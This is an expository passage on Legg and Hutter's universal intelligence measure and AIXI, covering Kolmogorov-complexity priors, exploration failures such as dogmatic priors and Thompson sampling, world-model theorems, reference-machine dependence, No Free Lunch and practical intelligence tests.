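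Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI avoids this problem by starting with every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Infinitely many will also fit whatever the agent has seen so far. AIXI therefore relies on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Intelligence tests also rely on a preference for simpler explanations. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, because the kth number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. We can't determine from these four numbers which formula is right, so we choose the simpler one.

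The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. Most long strings have no such short program. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can therefore be printed by a program that is more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

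A different reference machine would give different complexities. However, the new machine can run any program written for the old one if it also receives a translator program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to a string's complexity. This length is the same for every string.

The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. AIXI gives the environment a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), so each additional bit halves the weight, and an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. (The formula for universal intelligence uses the same weights to combine an agent's scores.)

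After a history h, AIXI compares all the policies it could follow from then on. For each policy π, it calculates

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(h) × V(π, ν, h)

where the sum covers every computable environment ν. It then takes the action that the policy with the highest total prescribes.

The factor 2^(−K(ν)) is the prior weight. The factor ν(h) is the probability that ν would produce the percepts in h given the agent's actions, so an environment that rules out something the agent has seen contributes nothing to the sum. Multiplying these two factors and rescaling gives the current probability of each environment, as in the coin game. The last factor, V(π, ν, h), is the reward the agent can still expect if it follows π in ν.

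AIXI has to choose one policy for all these environments because it doesn't know which one is real. However, the policy can respond to future percepts, so the total includes the benefit of anything AIXI may learn. AIXI explores when this benefit is greater than the reward it gives up.

If the two coin hypotheses were the only environments and had the priors given earlier, the rule would produce the guesses in the table. For example, after three rounds with two heads each, guessing 2 has an expected reward of 0.65 × 0.64 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.50 in the next round. Planning further ahead doesn't help in this game, because no guess affects later rounds.

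No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every string. A short program that is still running might eventually print the string, and there is no general way to find out whether it will. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were available, calculating the expected rewards accurately would be infeasible.

### Good choices and lucky ones

An agent that reasons well can still make a disastrous choice. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" The questioner hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. After a few experiments, an intelligent player will say yes every time. But the questioner plans to shoot the player for saying yes to the 13th note, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

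During the first 12 rounds, the hypotheses "yes always wins the note" and "yes wins the note except the 13th time, when it is fatal" give the same probability to everything the player sees, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. The player can only use the prior to choose between them, and the prior gives the fatal rule less weight because its description has to include the exception. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if they sometimes fail.

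Whether "yes" is a good choice also depends on the stakes. Eight $10 notes are left in the 13th round. A player who cares only about the money should say yes unless the chance that it is fatal exceeds one in eight, because saying no gives up $10 for certain to protect the other $70. A player who values life more highly should say no at a much lower probability, but only with some reason to suspect "yes" in particular, since an equally simple rule would make "no" fatal in that round.

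### Learning by acting

The coin game requires only good predictions, because the player sees every toss. In most environments, an agent sees the results of the actions it takes but not of the actions it didn't take.

A bad prior is much more harmful to an agent than to a predictor. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff developed a method of predicting sequences that also gives simpler explanations more weight. Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this method makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence of bits, and that changing the reference machine raises the limit by only a constant. A predictor sees every mistake and can correct it, whereas an agent with a bad prior may avoid the one action that would show it was wrong. AIXI eventually predicts the rewards of its own policy accurately, but not necessarily those of actions it never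 takes.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions: a safe one, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one, which gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. It starts with a probability of 1/2 that the risky action always gives 0 and 1/4 that it gives 1 from the start. The remaining 1/4 covers all the later steps at which the reward could change to 1.

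Always taking the safe action is worth 0.5. If the agent instead tries the risky action first and stays with it only if it yields a reward, the expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

If the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action never gives a reward is then 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than the safe 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent misses half the available reward from then on, even though it made the right decision according to its own probabilities.

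### Doors that lock

Exploration is more dangerous when the agent can't undo its actions. Suppose a corridor has two doors, and each locks permanently behind the agent. The left door leads to a room with a reward of 1 in every cycle, and the right door leads to a room with no reward. A second environment is identical except that the rooms are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before it chooses a door.

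If the agent goes left with probability p, its value, on the scale from 0 to 1, is p in the original environment and 1 − p in the mirror image. The two values add up to 1, so no agent can get more than 0.5 in both, although an agent that knew which environment it was in would get 1. More computing power doesn't help. If the doors did not lock, the agent could try one and move to the other room in the next cycle if it was wrong. With a discount factor of 0.95, a wrong first choice would then lower its value by only 5 per cent of the maximum.

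Environments like these also make one standard of optimality useless. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is, even one that never does anything, when the environments include all computable ones. If a rival acts differently from a given policy at some point, some computable environment gives that policy the maximum reward from then on and gives the rival nothing.

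### Optimality in the long run

No agent can do its best in every environment from the start, so researchers have looked for guarantees about eventual performance. In 2002, Hutter proved one for classes of environments in which a single policy eventually approaches the best possible performance, whichever environment is the real one. He calls such a policy self-optimising, and showed that if a class has one, the Bayesian agent with hypotheses covering that class is self-optimising too. The Bayesian agent maximises a weighted average of its values in all these environments. If it kept falling short in one of them, the self-optimising policy would have a higher average, which is impossible.

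The guarantee applies to Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to any state, as long as its horizon keeps growing. It doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because that class includes both versions of the corridor with locking doors, and no policy does well in both. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can fail at bandit problems with some reference machines. Legg and Hutter's earlier claim, from 2007, was therefore too strong. They wrote that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum wherever a general agent can achieve this, including in bandit problems.

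Another standard, asymptotic optimality, requires only that an agent eventually does as well as it still can from wherever it has ended up. An agent behind the wrong door meets this standard because nothing it does there makes any difference. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, although according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), it was once expected to meet a strong version of the standard there. AIXI fails because it explores too little, like the agent that gave up after step 100.

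Leike and Hutter showed that the prior can almost entirely stop AIXI from exploring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of their construction that starts with any computable policy, such as always sitting still. It pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent sits still but never gives reward again once the agent does anything else. The prior gives each twin much more weight than the original, say 99 times as much.

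While the agent sits still, each environment and its twin produce the same percepts with the same probabilities, so the evidence never changes the ratio of their weights. If the agent moved, it would have a 99 per cent chance of getting no further reward, so moving is worth at most 0.01. The agent therefore sits still as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With such a prior, AIXI may play an inferior slot machine forever if the machine pays anything. AIXI may also predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when random guesses would get half right.

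Leike and Hutter call reference machines that produce a dogmatic prior unnatural, but nobody has found a generally accepted definition of a natural machine. For a threshold of 0.01, their machine needs at most seven extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one, so a rule that machines must be able to imitate each other with few extra bits would not exclude it when the policy is also simple.

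### Exploring more than a Bayesian would

An agent can overcome its prior by exploring more than it would through Bayesian reasoning alone. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that picks a hypothesis at random, with each hypothesis's probability equal to its current weight. For one effective horizon, the agent acts as if this hypothesis were true, and then it picks again. After two rounds of two heads in the coin game, such an agent would have a 42 per cent chance of acting as if the coins were biased and guessing 2.

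The weight of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps picking it from time to time. If a false hypothesis predicts higher rewards, the agent eventually tests the prediction and finds it wrong. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value still available shrinks to zero, as long as the prior gives the true environment some weight. The agent may keep making serious mistakes, but less and less often. If it can also recover from its mistakes, and its discounting meets some mild conditions, its average reward approaches that of the best policy followed from the beginning.

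Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward in the short run. In an example based on one by Leike and colleagues, an agent knows that one slot machine always pays 0.96, that one of 1,000 others always pays 1 and that the rest pay nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, a Bayesian agent plays the known machine forever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the others before it finds the best one, which pays only 0.04 more per cycle.

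*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives a stronger guarantee for an agent called Inq. If Inq's horizon is bounded, the gap itself, not just its expected size, shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Occasional random actions would not be enough because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t could miss something visible only very rarely. If an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of times the agent explores at those steps over its entire life is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

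### The danger of exploring enough

One of the "Curiosity" paper's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment has to test such possibilities, even when it considers them unlikely.

Suppose the agent has jumped off a wall three times and landed hard each time. Some computable environment matches everything that has happened so far but gives the maximum reward forever after a fourth jump. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must jump again. After the fourth jump, the same argument applies to a fifth. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will repeat infinitely often every behaviour that a program can describe, as long as the circumstances for it keep arising. They assume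 that the real environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward forever.

If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. It can avoid destruction only if it stops getting opportunities to make them, for example because somebody locks it away. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

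The theorem applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment, and it gives no estimate of how long they will last. It is a good argument against making asymptotic optimality a design goal, but not a forecast for any particular machine. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's tendency to stop exploring is reasonable under the circumstances. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't penalize this tendency either, because AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

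Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person, so its safety depends on whether the mentor knows which experiments to avoid. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's choices, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

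### Does success require a model?

AIXI's hypotheses are models of its environment, which it uses to predict the consequences of its actions. Many agents learn without building such a model, and researchers call their methods model-free. Legg and Hutter's simplest learning agent keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. Q-learning doesn't predict the next state either.

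A model is most useful when the goal changes. A Q-learning agent that has learned to control the living room's temperature has estimates of how much reward heating and cooling bring at each temperature. If somebody turns the room into a sauna, these estimates become wrong, and the agent has to correct them by trial and error. An agent with a model of the heater only has to learn the new rewards, and can then calculate the best policy.

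The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough variety of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

The environments are Markov decision processes without rewards. The agent sees the whole state, and the rules never change. There are finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is its number of steps. An agent has a maximum failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least 1 −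 δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem states that for n greater than 1, anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ of this probability that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for agents that can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.0075 for depth 10,001. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the bound approaches zero as the depth increases. An agent that can handle very long tasks must therefore have learned the rules accurately, even if it often fails where a perfect agent would succeed.

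The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose turning on a heater warms a cold room with probability 0.7. The agent has to try this 10 times, letting the room cool in between, and can aim for either "at most r successes" or "more than r successes". If r is 6, the best choice is "more than 6", which has a probability of 0.65. If r is 7, the best choice is "at most 7", which has a probability of 0.62. If the two options require different first actions, a perfect agent's first action shows which one it chose. Its switch between r = 6 and r = 7 shows that the heater works between about 64 and 74 per cent of the time, and more attempts narrow this range.

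The result depends on the agent pursuing goals with several steps. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not its probability of success. In the Two Coins Game, guessing 1 is best whenever each coin lands heads between a third and two-thirds of the time, so no one can work out the exact odds from a perfect player's guesses. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of even an optimal agent of this kind may contain no information about the transition probabilities.

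They also tested a simplified version of their method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the rules with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the theorem's conditions on the agent are stricter than necessary, at least in simple environments.

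The theorem does not cover environments that the agent sees only in part, or those where it can reach a place it can't return from. It also allows the agent to be ignorant of rare transitions. Most importantly, it shows that the environment's rules can be reconstructed from the agent's policy, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Brooks may therefore be right that designers don't have to build in a model, even if a sufficiently versatile agent ends up with the equivalent of one.

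The theorem covers many goals in a single environment, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in many environments. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which captures what causes what. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals under fixed rules. If a lamp and a heater always come on together, an agent can achieve its goals without knowing whether one controls the other, but it needs to know once somebody removes the lamp.

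## Combining performance across many environments

An agent that does well in one environment may be only a specialist, as Deep Blue was at chess. To measure how well an agent does in general, Legg and Hutter add up its values in many environments. They therefore had to decide which environments to include and how much each should count.

Legg and Hutter wanted the set of environments to be as broad as possible, but they could not use every conceivable function μ. Most of these functions have no finite description, so no computer could run them in a test, and most have no structure for an agent to learn. The set therefore includes only environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an environment can still behave randomly. For example, a program can give each result of a fair coin toss a probability of 1/2, even though it cannot predict the result. Legg and Hutter also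 require that the rewards never add up to more than 1.

Some critics object that the physical universe may not be computable, in which case the set would leave out the environment that matters most. Legg and Hutter reply that physicists know of no law that is uncomputable in this sense, even in quantum theory or chaotic systems. Even if physicists found one, a computable approximation would still be very accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent that coped with computable environments would probably cope with the real one.

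The set is infinite, so its members can't all count equally. If each had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity. Some environments must therefore count more than others, and Legg and Hutter use the same weights as AIXI's prior. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ in the set, V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ on the reference machine. (Υ is the Greek letter upsilon.) On this machine, no complete program can be the beginning of a longer one. That rule ensures that the weights add up to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

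### Complexity and difficulty

Legg and Hutter chose these weights so that agents would benefit, on average, from using Occam's razor. In the number puzzle 2, 4, 6, 8, an agent that always guesses 10 will be wrong in environments where the next number is 58. But those environments take longer programs to describe and therefore get less weight, so the agent gains more from the simple cases than it loses in the others.

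A complex environment need not be difficult, and a simple one can be. This matters because the measure gives the least weight to the most complex environments, which may seem odd to people who think of intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment in which the agent's actions affect its observations in intricate ways, but the reward is always as high as possible. The agent has little hope of predicting what it will observe next, yet it gets the maximum reward even if it does nothing. Chess, by contrast, has short rules, but nobody has found a short description of how to play it well.

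Legg and Hutter consider a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. They could have weighted environments by this kind of difficulty, but Occam's razor is a rule for comparing explanations of the environment, not solutions to the problem it poses. An agent that doesn't yet know which environment it is in has to judge how plausible each explanation is, including details that turn out not to affect the reward.

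Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, questions this reasoning. Shorter programs are better as explanations of what an agent has seen, but a measure of intelligence uses programs as questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard acknowledges that this can't work for an infinite set, because the weights must eventually shrink towards zero, and that there is also a case for weighting environments by how likely they are to occur.

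The disagreement is about what the weights represent. If they are the probabilities of encountering each environment, simpler environments should count more, assuming Occam's razor is right. But if they are like marks on an exam, an examiner would be unlikely to give most of the marks to the easiest questions. Hibbard points out that under the existing weights, a lucky early choice in a simple environment may count for more than good choices in a very difficult one.

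### From random actions to AIXI

To see whether the formula ranks agents sensibly, Legg and Hutter apply it to a series of increasingly capable agents. The first acts at random. It collects some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it doesn't exploit even simple patterns. Legg and Hutter expect it to have the lowest score of any agent that isn't trying to do badly.

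The simplest learner keeps a table of average rewards. It finds basic patterns in a great many environments, so it should score higher than the random agent. It should also score higher than Deep Blue, which gets a high value in only one environment, which has a small weight, and misses even trivial patterns in the others.

The table fails when the right action depends on what the agent did before. In one environment, the agent can go up or down and observes nothing. In cycle k, it receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its last two actions were different and nothing if they were the same. The best policy is to alternate, which earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4. The simple learner keeps only one average for "up" and one for "down", regardless of the previous action. If an agent chooses "up" with a fixed probability p, two successive actions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than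 1/2, so its expected total reward is at most 1/8.

An agent with a longer memory keeps separate averages for each combination of its last two actions, observations and rewards. It can learn that "down" brings a reward after "up", and "up" after "down". Legg and Hutter argue that this agent can adapt to everything the simpler one can, and so scores higher in general.

This is plausible, but they do not prove it. A larger table takes longer to fill, and because total reward is limited, a delay loses the agent much of it. In the alternating environment, half of the total reward comes in cycle 3, and after ten rewards only about a thousandth is left. An agent that needs that long to notice the pattern gains almost nothing from noticing it. Memory helps more in versions of the game where the rewards shrink more slowly.

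The agent that also considers its next two rewards ranks one step higher, because it climbs the playground slide when the others rest at the bottom. Legg and Hutter concede that beyond this point it is usually hard to establish by theory which of two agents scores higher. They are unsure even where a person would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

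AIXI has the highest score of any agent. Before an agent has seen anything, every environment is still possible, and the total that AIXI maximises at that point is exactly the formula for universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed around AIXI, so AIXI's top position follows from the definition and is not independent evidence for it.

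### Changing the reference machine

The weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. Suppose there are only three environments, and a generalist does fairly well in two of them while a specialist does perfectly in the third.

| Environment | Length on machine A | Length on machine B | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 11 bits | 0.6 | 0 |
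| 2 | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 1 |

On machine A, the three weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. The generalist scores 0.6/8 + 0.5/32 ≈ 0.091, and the specialist scores 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001. On machine B, the weights are 1/2,048, 1/32 and 1/4. The same two agents then rank in the opposite order, with the generalist scoring about 0.016 and the specialist 0.25.

Switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of a translator program, and here an 8-bit translator in each direction would account for all the differences. Eight bits hardly matter to the complexity of a million-bit string, but each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, so 8 bits can multiply one agent's score by up to 256 and divide another's by as much. An agent would be certain to keep its lead only if its score were more than 256 × 256 = 65,536 times its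 rival's.

Hibbard showed how to build a reference machine that favours whichever environment we choose. If we choose chess, the one-bit program "1" specifies chess, which gives it a weight of 1/2. The program for every other environment begins with, say, 11 zeros, followed by that environment's program on an ordinary machine, so all the other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. An agent's universal intelligence is then half its value at chess, plus less than 0.001 for everything else.

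One of the environments Leike and Hutter constructed in 2015 gives zero reward forever if an agent takes the same first action as AIXI, and maximum reward forever if it takes any other. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

This is consistent with AIXI's position at the top of the scale, because that result assumes that AIXI and the measure use the same machine. If the machines differ, AIXI can score almost as low as any agent could. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable policy, even one that never does anything, some machine gives nearly the highest possible score. They do this with the kind of dogmatic prior that can stop AIXI from exploring.

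If only the first m cycles count, there is a machine on which all agents score the same. Each of its programs starts with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. Every string of m bits is equally likely, so the environment in effect receives random actions whatever the agent does.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped define, is "entirely subjective" because it depends so much on the choice of reference machine. That machine is a free parameter, like the discount factor that Legg and Hutter rejected in 2007.

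### The search for a natural machine

All of these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter knew that scores depend on the machine, and suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They also thought that the ranking of the simple agents, from random actions to two-step lookahead, did not depend much on the machine as long as the choice was natural. The 2015 results don't refute this, but they make it important to define "natural".

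One possible requirement is that the machine needs only a short translator to run programs written for some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that this only moves the problem, because somebody then has to choose the standard machine.

The physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid any such choice. He imagined jumping at random from machine to machine, with jumps more likely when the program that translates between the two machines is short. If the proportion of time spent at each machine had settled to a fixed value, that value would have been a natural weight for the machine. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no such stable proportions exist.

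Hibbard suggests a less abstract measure, with environments written in an ordinary programming language and limits on the minimum and maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few tiny programs from dominating the score. The maximum makes the number of environments finite, so longer programs could even count for more than shorter ones. Actions and observations would be numbers, so similar actions would usually have similar results, as they do in the physical world. This is a reasonable way to build a useful measure, but somebody still has to choose the language and the limits, and the measure no longer covers every computable environment.

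Another response is to accept that scores depend on the choice of machine. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that this might be an advantage, since there are many kinds of intelligence. A tester measuring chess intelligence could pick a machine on which chess-related environments have short programs. This works if testers state which machine they are using, but a score can then be interpreted only relative to that machine.

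### Rewards and punishments

Legg and Hutter's rewards are never negative, so an agent can gain from good luck without losing from bad luck. An agent that repeats one action forever still gets a positive score, because that action happens to be rewarded in some environments. Alexander and Hutter allow rewards from −1 to 1 and look for a machine on which this kind of luck cancels out.

Suppose the sauna has a twin with all its rewards reversed, so the agent gets −1 when the room is hot, −0.3 when it is warm and 0 when it is cold. (For simplicity, the example ignores the limit on total reward.)

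| Policy | Sauna | Reversed sauna | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heat | 4.3 | −4.3 | 0 |
| Heat once, then keep heating if the reward was positive and otherwise cool | 4.3 | −0.3 | 4.0 |
| Heat once, then keep heating if the reward was negative and otherwise cool | 0.3 | −4.3 | −4.0 |

The first policy ignores its rewards, so its gain in one room cancels its loss in the other. The third policy responds to each reward as the second would respond to the negative of that reward. Alexander and Hutter call two such agents duals of each other, and use the same term for an environment and its counterpart with reversed rewards. They prove that an agent's value in an environment is the negative of its dual's value in the dual environment.

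If the reference machine gives every environment the same complexity as its dual, dual agents have opposite scores. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score must be 0. Alexander and Hutter show how to give any machine this symmetry by requiring every program to start with an extra bit that specifies whether to use the rewards as they are or reverse them.

They offer symmetry as one answer to what makes a machine suitable. The answer is only partial, because the same conversion can turn a machine that favours chess into one that favours chess and reversed chess equally. Deep Blue would score 0 on any symmetric machine, since it tries to win whether winning brings a reward or a punishment. This fits the view that an intelligent agent can take on new goals, but it means a symmetric machine can't measure the chess ability of a program whose goal is built in.

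Negative rewards complicate the theory. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever, their total never settles on a value, so the theory has to exclude such environments. Negative scores are also hard to interpret. Somebody who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test must know as much as somebody who gets them all right, and may have wanted to fail. One could therefore ignore the minus sign and call an agent with a very negative score intelligent. Alexander and Hutter don't take sides. They regard the signed score as a measure of performance, and its absolute value as a measure of how consistently an agent can push its rewards to either extreme.

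### No Free Lunch

Some critics say a universal measure of intelligence is impossible because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to this theorem, all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all finite problems.

In a small example, an agent walks through two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and presses one button in each room. Each button gives a reward of 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible environments. An agent that always presses red gets an average total reward of 1 across all 16. An agent that repeats its first colour if it gave a reward of 1, and switches if it didn't, gets the same average, because what happened in the first room carries no information about the second.

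Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because the theorem requires all environments to have equal weight. In the example, suppose we count only the two environments in which one colour is rewarded in both rooms and the other never is. The agent that learns from the first room now averages 1.5, while the agent that always presses red still averages 1.

Hibbard proved a version of the theorem for agents in finite environments. His environments are machines with a fixed number of internal states, and they never return to an earlier state. If all machines with the same number of states count equally, every agent's score is the average of the available rewards. The proof pairs machines that are identical except for the reward for one action in one state. Because that state can't occur twice, the agent behaves the same way in both machines until it reaches the state,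 and it can't tell beforehand which reward the action will bring. If states could recur, the agent could repeat an action that had been rewarded before.

Hibbard argues that the physical universe never repeats a state either, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. His result therefore supports Legg and Hutter's view that a useful measure has to favour environments in which the past is a guide to the future, but it does not show that program length is the right way to do this.

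Legg and Hutter also wondered whether a more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents. If humans could exceed that limit, that would prove that something in them is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter later showed that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Such an agent follows a table of AIXI's choices for the first k cycles and then repeats one action forever. If k is large enough, the remaining rewards barely affect the score. There could still be a limit for agents that people could actually build.

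### Behaviour, understanding and computing power

That agent is much like the machine in Ned Block's objection, which also looks up every reply in a table. The agent could achieve nearly the highest possible universal intelligence without working anything out. But the theorem shows that a suitable table exists, not how to fill it in. With three possible percepts per cycle, a table for 100 cycles would need more than 10^47 entries.

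Legg and Hutter accept this consequence because they judge agents only by their performance. The engineer Ricardo Gudwin has a similar informal definition of intelligence, but he thinks that a test also has to examine a system's architecture. The computer scientist David Dowe argued that a machine should have to compress its knowledge of a subject, which would exclude look-up tables.

In a related objection, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. The answers may be perfect, yet Searle denies that there is any understanding. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance in some well-defined situation, the formula already covers that situation, so universal intelligence is partly a measure of understanding. If understanding has no such effect, they think it has no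 practical importance, and they are not sure how anyone would define it. They treat consciousness, free will and emotion in the same way, without denying that these exist. As with Block's table, the dispute is about what the word "intelligence" should cover.

A more practical problem is that the formal definition ignores how much computation an agent uses. In the formal loop, the environment waits for the agent's action, so a player who takes a century over each move can score as well as one who takes a second, whereas real opponents and falling objects do not wait. The AI researcher Pei Wang instead defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen cites a survey of AI researchers and engineers in which 56 per cent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, the most support for any of the nine definitions.

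Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as a separate quantity, the intelligence an agent achieves per unit of computation, though they do not consider it unimportant. This separation makes sense for a definition, because one can always divide the score by the computation used. It is less helpful for comparing real agents, which usually have to trade intelligence against computation.

### Judged by Carnap's criteria

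Chen's January 2026 comparison of definitions places Legg and Hutter's in a family that defines intelligence through an agent's relationship with its environment. Of Carnap's four criteria, this family does best on simplicity. It can also be exact if testers measure adaptation by the range of tasks an agent can handle. Otherwise, "adaptation" means different things for animals, which adapt to survive, and for machines.

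The family does worse on similarity to the everyday concept. Chen considers it too broad, since bacteria adapt, some viruses infect several species, and tardigrades survive freezing and extreme pressure, yet few people call any of them intelligent. He also thinks it emphasises reactions to the present environment, neglects planning, and lacks a connection to mental abilities. Birds, for example, migrate successfully, but partly by instinct.

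These criticisms apply more to the word "adaptation" than to the formula. Universal intelligence is a matter of degree, so a bacterium can have a very low score without counting as intelligent in the everyday sense. Surviving in a freezer is also different from achieving many goals. As for planning, an agent that looks ahead gets more reward in the playground slide example than one that doesn't, and AIXI considers all possible futures. The definition does lack a connection to mental abilities, but Legg and Hutter intended this. Chen considers requiring the agent to act on beliefs and desires, but decides against it because the definition would become less exact and harder to test.

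His objection about testing is the strongest. An overall score requires adding up results from every environment, but nobody can list all environments, and any selection may differ from the ones that matter in reality. The infinite sum is not a problem in itself because, as Hibbard notes, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score on any reference machine. But K is uncomputable, so no general procedure can work out the exact weights of those environments. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition, and suggest replacing K with a computable measure that accounts for a program's running time as well as its length.

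## Tests built on the framework

A test can't use the infinite sums and uncomputable weights that a definition can contain, so its designers need a finite sample of environments, a limit on the length of each trial, and a computable measure of complexity. They also need a fresh start for each trial, because the value V(π, μ) describes an agent that begins with an empty history. Testers can meet this condition for a program by wiping its memory between trials, but not for people, who remember the games they have learned.

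Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also takes account of time. For each program that produces an environment, they calculate

program length + log(longest response time)

and the environment's complexity is the lowest result. The response time is how long the program takes to return a percept, and only a fixed number of cycles count. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that sometimes needs 1,024 steps gives 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that never needs more than 8 steps gives 25 + 3 = 28, so it counts as simpler although it is longer. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests a similar remedy, which is to restate the definition using the Speed Prior, a set of weights that favours fast programs.

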